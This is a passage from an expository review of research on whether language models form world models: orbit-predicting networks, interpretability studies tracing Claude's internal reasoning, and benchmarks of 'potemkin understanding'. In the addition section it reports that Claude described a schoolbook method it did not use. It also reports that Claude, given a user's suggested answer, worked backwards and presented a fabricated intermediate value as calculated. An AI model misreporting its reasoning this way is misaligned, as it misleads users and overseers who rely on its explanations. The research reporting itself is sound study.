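By this formula, doubling the number of tokens requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. A network can also avoid the problem by taking the coordinates as plain numbers. The original researchers had found that this worked less well, because small errors build up when a network predicts from its own predictions. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. Networks using plain numbers then predicted orbits better than those using tokens at every amount of data tested.

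But these networks did not learn Newton's law either. When they could see the last 100 positions, their activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues let the network see only the last two positions, its activations encoded the force better (0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). They call the long-memory model Keplerian and the short-memory model Newtonian.

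Two positions are enough because of how motion works. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed. The last term bends the path toward the sun and depends on the planet's acceleration, which is force divided by mass. A network that sees only two positions can't predict the next one by extending an ellipse, so it must compute the last term.

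The result warrants some caution because, in the equation, the quantity that the network has to add to a straight line is the force, up to a constant. Finding it with a probe therefore shows little more than that the network predicts accurately. All the simulated planets also orbited the same sun, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. And the probe shows that the activations contain the force, but not whether the network would use it when learning a new task, which is what the inductive bias probe tests.

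A second reply is that the inductive bias probe relies on fine-tuning, which changes the network and may destroy what researchers are trying to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and found that fine-tuning made the network's deeper layers discard quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass. When they left the network unchanged and trained a linear probe on its activations, the probe recovered a force that falls with the square of the distance. On unfamiliar systems, the probe's predictions had a correlation above 0.90 with the true values, compared with about 0.05 after fine-tuning.

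The two replies may both be right, even though one holds that the network had a poor picture of space and the other that it contained the force all along. Liu and colleagues looked at the vectors for the input tokens, and a network that predicts positions so accurately must work out distances better in its later layers than those vectors suggest. Still, neither reply fully answers the original complaint. A physicist who learns a new task does not forget how far away the sun is. If a little fine-tuning makes a network drop the distance, the network had the information but did not prioritize it for new problems.

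### What imitation selects for

These replies show that imitation training can produce a correct model. Next-token prediction on random walks produced a detailed street map, and next-position prediction can produce either ellipses or forces. But in each case the result depended on choices outside the training objective, such as which routes to include, how to divide up space, and how many past positions the network receives. The networks with a long memory, which fitted ellipses, predicted orbits more accurately than those with a short one, because a whole curve is less sensitive to noise than two points. A developer who wanted only low error would therefore have chosen Kepler's ellipses over the deeper theory of forces.

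An ellipse is a correct and compact description of an orbit, so a network that encodes its shape has a world model of planetary motion in the minimal sense. That model does not carry over to other problems, but this should not count as a failure to understand orbits. The network saw only two-body orbits, which Kepler described without Newton's law, so its training data did not require a more general model.

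The small networks show that almost perfect prediction is possible with hardly any map, so good performance on familiar questions can't show that a large language model has one. Language models may still have such maps. The taxi networks could learn about Manhattan only from lists of turns, whereas a language model's training text includes street directories, travel guides and descriptions of the grid. It also includes Newton's law of gravity, so the model doesn't have to rediscover it. However, human writing is selective, so it may resemble the shortest paths more than the random walks.

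In the Manhattan paper, Vafa and colleagues also ran the tests on eight language models of the time, using puzzles about seating three people in three seats. The models did poorly on the tests, although GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the seating. When two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, GPT-4 often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored 0.21 on compression. The best of the eight models scored 0.53.

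The orbit paper includes a small test of three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Vafa and colleagues gave each model 450 positions of a planet, with the force at ten of them, and asked for the remaining forces. The models' answers were mostly poor and implied incorrect laws. The prompt described the planet and the sun but called the values only "outcomes", so the models had to recognise that these were gravitational forces. That is harder than stating Newton's law on request, and it may be where the models failed, much as models misapply some concepts they can define correctly.

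## Reasoning steps traced inside Claude and other language models

A wrong answer about gravitational forces doesn't show where a model's reasoning failed. In the Othello and Manhattan studies, researchers could search the network for states they already knew about, such as the colour of a disc or the position of a taxi. But nobody has a complete list of what a language model should represent when it answers a question about Texas. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, have therefore tried to find the concepts in a model's activations and then trace how one leads to another.

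### Features and the Golden Gate Bridge

A feature is a direction in a network's activations that stands for a concept. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, searched for features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They assumed that a model can hold more concepts than it has dimensions by storing them as directions that barely overlap. They then trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a sum of such directions:

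activation ≈ constant + strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

The autoencoder's loss rises when the sum differs from the real activation and when many features are active at once. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. The sums accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature was one of these. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. It responded more weakly to similar bridges and other monuments. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when this feature is active. The label therefore describes only the feature's strongest responses.

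Researchers can also test what a feature does by amplifying it. For 24 hours in May 2024, the public could talk to a version of the model with the bridge feature amplified. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, this model suggested spending $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. Beckmann and Queloz report that Claude described the bridge as its own physical form when the feature was held at ten times its normal maximum.

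The feature clearly affects what the model writes, but this is weak evidence of reasoning, because amplifying almost anything associated with the bridge might make a model keep mentioning it. To find out whether a concept contributes to an inference, researchers need to change the concept while the model is making the inference.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced reasoning steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They looked for circuits, which are groups of features that influence one another and together produce an output. They first built a replacement model that uses 30 million features in place of Claude's neurons. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered later features and the final answer, then diagrammed the strongest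 links. Because the replacement model only approximates Claude, the diagram is a hypothesis, which they tested by changing features in Claude itself.

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. In the diagram, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led it to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

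The researchers then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. When they ran the Dallas prompt again with the "Texas" features suppressed and the "California" ones activated, Claude answered "Sacramento".

The answer "Sacramento" is better evidence than the bridge experiment because it is so specific. If the "California" features only made Californian words more likely, Claude might as well have said "Los Angeles". "Sacramento" is the result of applying "capital of" to California. But the diagram also contained direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed Texas. Claude seems to have both the two-step inference and a shortcut, and at the intervention strengths the researchers used, the two-step inference determined the answer.

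### Rhymes chosen before the line is written

Claude produces one token at a time, but it can represent possible rhyme words before it starts a line of verse, not just when it reaches the end. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line.

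The "rabbit" features also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme, by activating features for comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". They inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. In one example, inserting "rabbit" produced a line that ended with "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

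In the carrot poem, changing these features had an effect only at the line break. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they studied. In the others, Claude may not have planned ahead, or the replacement model may have lacked the right features.

Planning of this kind is compatible with next-token prediction. The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows. Training also adjusts what a network computes at one token to help it predict later ones, as in the Othello networks.

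### How Claude adds 36 and 59, and how it says it does

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the sum, as features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and a feature that works like an entry in an addition table indicates that the sum ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

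The two paths together give the exact answer if the estimate is off by less than 5. Neither path needs to carry a one, because the estimate is based on both full numbers.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the same features as before had produced 95 in this conversation, so Claude's account of its calculation was false.

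Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. Human writing contains many explanations of carrying, and a model trained to predict that writing learns to produce them. But no text shows a network how to add 36 and 59 in its activations. Training penalised wrong answers, and gradient descent produced a mechanism that gave right ones. The model's explanation therefore imitates human writing, but the model developed its own method of calculation, even though people wrote the sums it learned from.

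The example therefore supports both sides of the argument about imitation. The explanation is fluent text unconnected to the process it is supposed to describe, as critics of language models would expect, but the sum comes from a mechanism that does arithmetic. Someone who had only the transcript would probably misidentify the model's method.

Claude may still understand addition. Carrying is a correct method, and a child who secretly counts on her fingers can still know how to carry. But Claude doesn't know how it works internally here. The same problem can affect reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In another experiment, the user suggested an answer to a problem too hard for Claude. Claude worked backwards from the suggestion to an intermediate value that would lead to it, then presented that value as if it had calculated it.

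The model also uses its addition mechanism in text without plus signs. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict when a measurement would end. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, although nothing in the citation indicates that a sum is needed. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

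### From memorised sums to a general rule

Claude's method for addition includes a memorised table for the last digits. The tiny network that learned addition on a 113-hour clock memorised answers at first, but eventually found a rule that covered every case. Researchers call this late shift "grokking", after a word for deep understanding in a Robert Heinlein novel. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on vacation.

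Measures of a network's internal complexity usually fall during grokking, as if the network were replacing a long list of answers with a short procedure. Training on fixed examples can therefore produce a general rule, though a long period of memorising may come first. It is harder to tell whether large language models go through such shifts for particular skills, because they learn many things at once.

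### Concepts that serve several purposes

If Claude understands that Dallas is in Texas, it should be able to use "Texas" for more than naming a capital. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested this flexibility in newer Claude models. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that many specialised brain processes share a small "global workspace". According to the theory, information that enters the workspace becomes available for speech, planning and reasoning, while most other processing stays outside it.

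The researchers looked for an equivalent by finding, for each word in the model's vocabulary, the direction that makes the model more likely to say that word at some point. They calculated this for each layer from

J = average of (change in the final activations / small change in this layer's activations),

taking the average over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J and converting the result into word scores gives a list of words that the model is disposed to say. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

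They repeated this with 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the expected new answer in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, as it should if the model uses the concept to work out the answer. This is evidence against another explanation, that the "spider" direction contains some of the direction for "8" and so the swap changes the answer directly.

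A further test used the same swap for several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. A model that stored each fact separately, with no shared concept of the country, would need a different edit for each question. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the directions used for number words may not match how it represents them.

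Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active of these directions at each token. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while most predictions of ordinary text stayed the same. The model could still classify the sentiment of a passage and answer multiple-choice questions, but it became much worse at translation and analogies. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

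Claude can also use the same information for one task inside this workspace and for another outside it. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Something similar may explain Claude's false account of addition, if it can use the estimate and the last digits to calculate the sum but not to describe its method. This is a guess, because the addition experiment used an older model and a different research method.

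The comparison with the brain is limited because information in the brain's workspace circulates in loops, whereas a language model computes each token in a single pass through its layers. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) is a commentary by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, whose questions to the Anthropic team led to some of the findings. The method yields a list of words, which is a more serious limitation for the question of understanding. Finding "spider", "legs" and "eight" together does not show how the model represents the relation between them.

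### Improbable and impossible events

Michael Lepori, who also led the word-grid experiments, and colleagues at Brown University tested whether language models distinguish events by how plausible they are. They gave several open models sentences about cooling a drink with ice (commonplace), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or "yesterday" (nonsensical). According to the university's account, carried by Neuroscience News as *How AI “Brain States” Decode Reality*, differences in the models' activations separated even improbable from impossible events with about 85% accuracy. The pattern began to appear in models with more than two billion parameters.

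This distinction would be hard to draw from simple word counts, since people rarely write about cooling drinks with either snow or fire. But richer word associations might work better, as they did for the locations of cities. The 85% score would be easier to interpret if we knew how static word vectors scored on the same sentences. To test whether the model uses this information, researchers could shift its representation of "snow" towards "impossible" and check whether it then denies that snow could cool a drink.

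The models also reflected human disagreement. When the people surveyed split about evenly over whether an event was impossible or merely improbable, as they might for cleaning a floor with a hat, the models' probabilities were also close to 50%. The researchers present this as a sign of human-like understanding. But one would expect the same result from a good imitator of human judgments, so it does little to answer Sutton's objection that language models learn what people would say instead of what would happen.

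### What the circuits leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even in those, the diagrams show only a small fraction of the model's computation. The method also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular earlier tokens, so it can miss a reasoning step that consists of selecting them.

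An incomplete diagram can still identify a real cause. Swapping Texas for California changed the answer in Claude itself, and discovering other mechanisms would not change that result. The selection of examples is a bigger problem for claims about how often models reason this way. The 50-prompt test by Gurnee and colleagues helps because it reports failures as well as successes, but it covers only short factual questions.

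A second difficulty is that several mechanisms nearly always run at the same time. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude uses one path that leads from Jordan to basketball and another that makes the names of sports in general more likely. So a correct answer doesn't show which path was responsible.

This weakens any general claim that Claude reasons or that it merely associates, but it doesn't make the inference less real where researchers have found it. People also memorize some answers that they could work out. Researchers can study what happens when the paths disagree by suppressing one of them or by asking about cases for which no shortcut exists.

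### Whether internal findings need behaviour

The philosophers Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that looking inside a model can't by itself settle what its states are. Suppose, for example, that researchers use a probe and find that a model represents a statement as true and uses it to produce answers. The model might believe the statement, or it might only accept it, as someone packing for a trip can plan for rain without believing it will rain. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model does.

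The rhyming poems raise a similar problem. Another philosopher, Williams, doubts that a planned rhyme is an intention, partly because other rhymes continue to influence the line, which suggests that the model hasn't committed to one. Friedman and Duede reply that people often choose a plan that leaves a good Plan B open. The same activations fit either description, and only a wider range of behaviour could show which is better. Friedman and Duede compare the problem to trying to discover flight by studying a single feather, an analogy they borrow from neuroscience.

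They concede that internal research is worth pursuing, and much of it already depends on behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important check on their diagrams. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how wide a range of behaviour the evidence must cover. "Sacramento" is one answer to one prompt, and calling the state behind it a belief about California would require many more answers to different prompts.

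Behavioural evidence also needs to be combined with internal evidence, as the addition example shows. A tester who saw only Claude's correct answer and its explanation would have had no reason to suspect two parallel paths. Researchers who know about the paths can design a behavioural test for them. For instance, they could look at the model's errors, because forgetting to carry makes an answer ten too low, while a bad estimate could make it ten too low or ten too high.

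### Keeping track of objects in stories

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, provide behavioural evidence of the kind Friedman and Duede ask for. They wrote a program that generates short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place. Each story is followed by a question about where one of the objects ended up. The simplest stories had one object and one location, and the hardest had four of each.

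They tested 48 people on all but the hardest stories. When people answered in their own words, accuracy fell from 87% on the simplest stories to 65% on the most complex they saw. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference, so the difficulty seems to come from the number of things to track. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, two open models with about 70 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at every level.

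Much smaller models also did well. The researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to correct and incorrect endings, so they could test models without post-training. In the Pythia family, accuracy rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion, and reached human level at 410 million. In the OLMo 2 family, post-training made models much better at answering questions in words but did not improve these probability scores. The ability therefore seems to come from next-token prediction. The experiments on Claude can't show this, because Claude has had extensive post-training.

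The models did about as well when the stories used made-up words or implausible objects, so familiar associations, such as keys often being in drawers, do not explain the results. But the stories come from templates in which the only changes are movements, so rules of thumb suited to such stories could still contribute.

People and models did not take the test under equal conditions. People had up to 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to read and answer the question, while a language model can consult every word of the story as it answers. The models' advantage may therefore come partly from memory. We also can't tell from the scores whether a model updates each object's location as the story proceeds or searches back for it when the question arrives. Earlier researchers traced circuits only for a simpler version of the task in which nothing moved.

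## Models that define a concept correctly and misapply it

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, can explain that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when researchers asked it to complete a poem in this scheme, it supplied a word that did not rhyme. When they asked whether the result rhymed, it correctly said no. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that no person would give this combination of answers. Someone who can explain the scheme and notice the failed rhyme would choose another word. The researchers call this kind of grasp of a concept "potemkin understanding", after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

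### Why a short exam can test a person

According to Mancoridis and colleagues, an exam can test understanding with a tiny fraction of the possible questions because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will make the same mistake in every haiku, so one well-chosen question can expose it.

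To make this precise, let X be all the texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation is a function f that assigns 1 to the texts it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. The correct interpretation is f*, and F is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set S is a smallest set of texts such that

if f is in F, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

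Suppose people hold only three views of what a haiku is: three lines of five, seven and five syllables (the correct view), three lines of five, eight and five, or any three lines. A single 5-8-5 poem is then a keystone set, because only people with the correct view will reject it. Suppose a model instead accepts any three-line poem that mentions a season. It will correctly reject a 5-8-5 poem about trains that mentions no season, but it will also reject a valid haiku about trains for the same reason. That haiku is a potemkin, a case that a system gets wrong even though it answered the keystone questions correctly.

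Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams written for people are valid for language models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. Strictly, it is enough for the exam to catch every mistake that models make, whether or not people make it too.

### Defining, classifying, writing and editing

The researchers tested whether models that defined a concept correctly could also use it. They chose 12 literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), 9 concepts from game theory (such as zero-sum games), and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy).

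For classification, a model had to decide whether an example was an instance of a concept. The literary examples came from the researchers and from recent poetry competitions, and economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. The examples for the biases were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, which three psychologists labeled by majority vote. For generation, a model had to write its own example of a concept and meet extra conditions, such as involving friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". For editing, a model had to change a text so that it became an instance of the concept or stopped being one.

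The seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they failed to use a concept they had defined correctly.

| Model | Classify, published rate | Classify, share wrong | Generate, share wrong | Edit, share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
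| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All models | 0.55 | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The two classification columns differ because the researchers scaled the published rate to allow for guessing:

potemkin rate = share of wrong answers / share that guessing would get wrong.

GPT-4o misclassified about 26.5% of the examples. Its rate is that share divided by the 50% error rate expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions, or 0.265 / 0.5 = 0.53. A rate of 1 therefore means that a model did no better than guessing, not that all its answers were wrong. The rates for generation and editing are the shares of failures, without this division.

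The averages combine subjects with very different results. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the seven, misclassified about 9% of the game theory examples, where the payoffs determine the answer, and 41% of the Reddit posts, where reasonable people could disagree about whether a writer is catastrophizing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed every generation and editing task on biases, while Gemini 2.0 Flash failed to generate a valid example of any game theory concept. But each model had only one attempt to generate an example of each concept, so these extremes come from about ten answers each.

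### Models as judges of their own examples

A model that misapplies a concept might have a wrong but stable idea of it, like the person who counts eight syllables, or it might apply the concept inconsistently. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five true and five false examples of each concept. Then, in separate queries, they asked each model whether each of its own examples was an instance of the concept.

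The incoherence score is twice the share of disagreements, so 1 again corresponds to guessing. The average was 0.22, meaning models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases. GPT-4o had the worst score, 0.64, and the reasoning model o3-mini had the best, 0.03.

Another test began with questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five more questions about the same concept, answer them and grade the answers. It also had to write and grade subtly wrong answers, so that a model couldn't score well by approving everything. In one case, Claude wrote a question about how two people are related if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins" but did not accept that answer when grading it.

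The researchers argue that every disagreement reveals a misunderstanding, either in the answer or in the grading. Since a model can also approve its own mistakes, they treat the rate as a lower bound on misunderstanding. It averaged 0.62, which corresponds to disagreement in 31% of cases. But in the grading prompt, they instructed models to accept an answer only if it was completely correct, including the reasoning, so a model that understood the concept could still reject a right answer over a minor slip.

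*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, points out that reasoning models contradicted themselves less often about examples but did no better on the MMLU test, where o3-mini had a rate of 0.66 and GPT-4o 0.46. Overly strict grading might explain this odd result.

Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, found similar strictness in newer models. They gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, 4,618 definitions from an international standard, along with versions made false by deleting a phrase or replacing key words. The models were much better at rejecting false definitions than at accepting real ones. The researchers had expected them to accept nearly all the real definitions and miss many of the false ones. Most models tended to look for faults in correct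 definitions, and some even invented faults. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, as it often noticed a problem but accepted the definition anyway. Explicit reasoning did not consistently help.

### Would people do better?

The LessWrong post objects that students sometimes memorize definitions they can't apply. If so, a definition is not a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter keystone that required several correct classifications as well as a definition, and found that models that met it did only modestly better on later questions. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. A student who gets 95% of such questions right would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

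The researchers defend their tasks with examples of mistakes that people who understand the concept would not make, but they did not test people on the tasks. Without human scores, we can't tell how much wider the gap between defining a concept and applying it is in models than in people. Some gap would be normal, since psycholinguists treat producing and comprehending language as related but distinct abilities, as *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) notes.

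The post also criticizes the scaling for making the failure rates look larger. Scaling is a reasonable way to allow for guessing, but a reader who takes 0.55 for a plain failure rate will think that models misclassified most of the examples, when they classified about 72% correctly. But the post also mistakenly halves the generation and editing rates, which the researchers had not doubled. Models failed 40% of the time on those tasks.

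Extra conditions in a task can make a model fail at generation even when it understands the concept. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a task in which the two halves of a seven-sentence text had to mirror each other. Claude Opus 4.7 showed that it had grasped the structure by drafting, counting and revising, but it miscounted by one word in two of the three sentence pairs and scored 0.33. A Llama model got full marks by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order.

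### Tests of newer models

The potemkin study tested models from early 2025 or before, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of its defining, classifying, generating and editing tasks on models from 2026. The closest test is a larger one of self-judgement, in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026). Ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, produced examples, explanations and questions based on 491 concepts and then judged them. The scale is the reverse of the potemkin study's, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

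When models judged examples they had written themselves, they scored 0.89 on average for examples meant to be valid and 0.67 for examples meant to be invalid. They therefore contradicted themselves in roughly 6% and 17% of these yes-or-no judgements. GPT-5.2 was about average on both, at 0.86 and 0.69. It did much worse when it had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer and then solve it, scoring 0.13, which is hardly distinguishable from chance.

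GPT-4o, the least coherent model in the earlier study, came close to perfect agreement on several of the 2026 tests that used examples and attributes. The scores therefore seem to depend heavily on the concepts chosen and the prompt wording, as well as on the model.

A model can also be consistent and wrong, like the person who always counts eight syllables. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models repeated more of the medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after controlling for medical knowledge. Within a single model, however, consistency about a concept did not predict mistakes about it.

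There is more direct evidence that recent models can state a rule and then fail to use it. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) had three models work out the laws of invented worlds. In one test, very different quantities all decayed at the same rate. Claude identified the rule in four of five trials, more than the other two models. But a typical error, even after a model had named the decay correctly, was to calculate the answer with a formula from ordinary physics. No model passed every stage in any of the 15 trials.

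*KLEAR* (2026) separates failures to apply knowledge from a lack of knowledge by using sets of Korean questions that require the same knowledge, applied in increasingly demanding ways. On the most demanding questions, eight models got between 63% and 94% right even when the prompt supplied the knowledge. Telling the models how to apply it raised their scores by another 3 to 15 percentage points.

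### Why definitions might be easier to learn

The gap may arise the same way Claude's false account of how it adds does. A model can learn a definition from the many texts that repeat it, but it may have to learn how to apply the definition separately. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) proposes this split to explain why models can describe how to compare decimals but can't compare them reliably. Claude Sonnet 4 even compared 9.90 and 9.11 correctly as a teaching example.

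*CORE* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined algebra exercises that GPT-4o had failed because of conceptual errors. In most cases, GPT-4o could still state the relevant concept correctly. One such concept was the Rational Root Theorem, which applies to fractions that solve a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. When such a fraction is in lowest terms, its numerator must divide the constant term and its denominator must divide the leading coefficient. For example, the solution of 2x − 3 = 0 is 3/2, where 3 divides the constant term, −3, and 2 divides the leading coefficient, 2. GPT-4o stated the theorem correctly but gave the wrong answer to a question that had swapped the numerator and denominator.

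Gao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train small models on quizzes about such concepts. In one version, when all of a model's attempts failed, they showed it the text of the concept and let it try again. The training improved one model's results on the textbook exercises by up to 9.3%. Rewarding correct use can therefore narrow the gap between defining a concept and applying it, as expected if imitation had taught the definition better than its application.

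Before this training, the same model answered 74% of the quizzes correctly. When the answer options were presented in four different orders, it answered only 46% of the quizzes correctly every time. Some of this drop is inevitable, since four independent attempts, each with a 74% chance of success, would all succeed only about 31% of the time. The model was therefore more consistent than it would have been if its attempts were independent, but many of its correct answers depended on the order of the options.

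### Physical concepts drawn as grids

*The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (2025) tests for the same gap with material that a model is unlikely to have memorized. It covers 52 physical concepts from high school, such as gravity, buoyancy and the reflection of light. Each question shows three pairs of simple coloured before-and-after grids, and the model must choose which of four concepts they illustrate. The grids for gravity might show an object falling to the ground or following a parabola. Annotators drew the grids for the main set of questions. For a second set, they took puzzles from ARC, a collection of abstract grid problems, choosing ones that reminded them of a physical concept.

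GPT-4 identified 95% of the concepts from Wikipedia definitions with the names blanked out, and annotators found no factual errors in its own descriptions. But it answered only 28% of the main test questions correctly when the grids were written as rows of numbers, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 45% with pictures, o3-mini scored 46.5% with numbers, and people scored 89.5%. People were allowed to ask GPT-4o to define any concept they were unsure of, so in some cases they were applying a definition the model had given them.

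The researchers checked whether the models failed because they couldn't read the grids. GPT-4o correctly described the objects and what had changed in 86.7% of 60 sampled pairs. Giving solved examples to GPT-4 didn't help, and neither did fine-tuning two smaller models on grids. Unfamiliarity with the format is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the failures.

But recognising gravity in a grid also requires working out what an annotator had in mind. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) shows that inferring a rule and applying one are different abilities. When 16 vision-language models were given accurate text descriptions of images, all but the smallest applied a stated rule almost perfectly. Yet ten of them got only 46% to 69% right when they had to infer the rule from examples. A model might fail the grid test because it can't find the pattern, even though it could apply the concept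 if someone named it.

The model's approach also affects its score. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.5% on the main test questions but 55% on the ARC puzzles, where people scored 78%. It tended to look for a rule that predicted the exact "after" grid, which works for ARC but not for most of the annotators' drawings. Nobody appears to have published results on this test for later models.

### When a gap would mean no understanding

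These experiments are good evidence that the models tested can define a concept correctly and still misapply it. They also give reason not to treat a model's exam results as proof that it has mastered a subject the way a successful student has. But potemkin understanding is a much weaker criticism than it sounds. Under the formal definition, a model has it if it answers the keystone questions correctly and misjudges a single other case, so a model that was wrong about one haiku in a million would have it.

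The gap would show that a model has no understanding of a concept only if the model applied the concept no better than superficial cues allow. The average of 72% on classification is well above guessing, although some of that margin could come from such cues. The failures would also have to persist when researchers removed other obstacles, such as extra conditions on the answer or the need to guess a hidden rule, and when they gave the model hints and solved examples. This matters because models tested on the word grids had accurate maps in their activations and used them more after seeing solved examples. None of these studies of definitions checked whether the models had an internal representation of the concept that influenced their answers.

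A model may have a concept even if its mistakes are unlike a person's. *Agentic Large Language Models* discusses "anthropocentric bias", which includes dismissing a capacity because a model does not exercise it in a recognisably human way. GPT-4o failed to produce a rhyme in a poem but correctly judged that the word it had used did not rhyme. One such judgement could be luck, but if the model could reliably tell good rhymes from bad ones, it would know something about rhyme that it had failed to use in the poem.

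## How well multimodal models judge space in images and video

A multimodal model takes in images or video as well as text, so it has some of the perceptual input that Bender and Koller's octopus lacked. Much of its training is still imitation, because it learns to produce the captions and answers that people write about pictures. A model could learn that beds are about two metres long from pictures of beds or from text in furniture catalogues, so a correct answer about the length of an ordinary bed doesn't show whether the model used the image.

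### Questions about a filmed room

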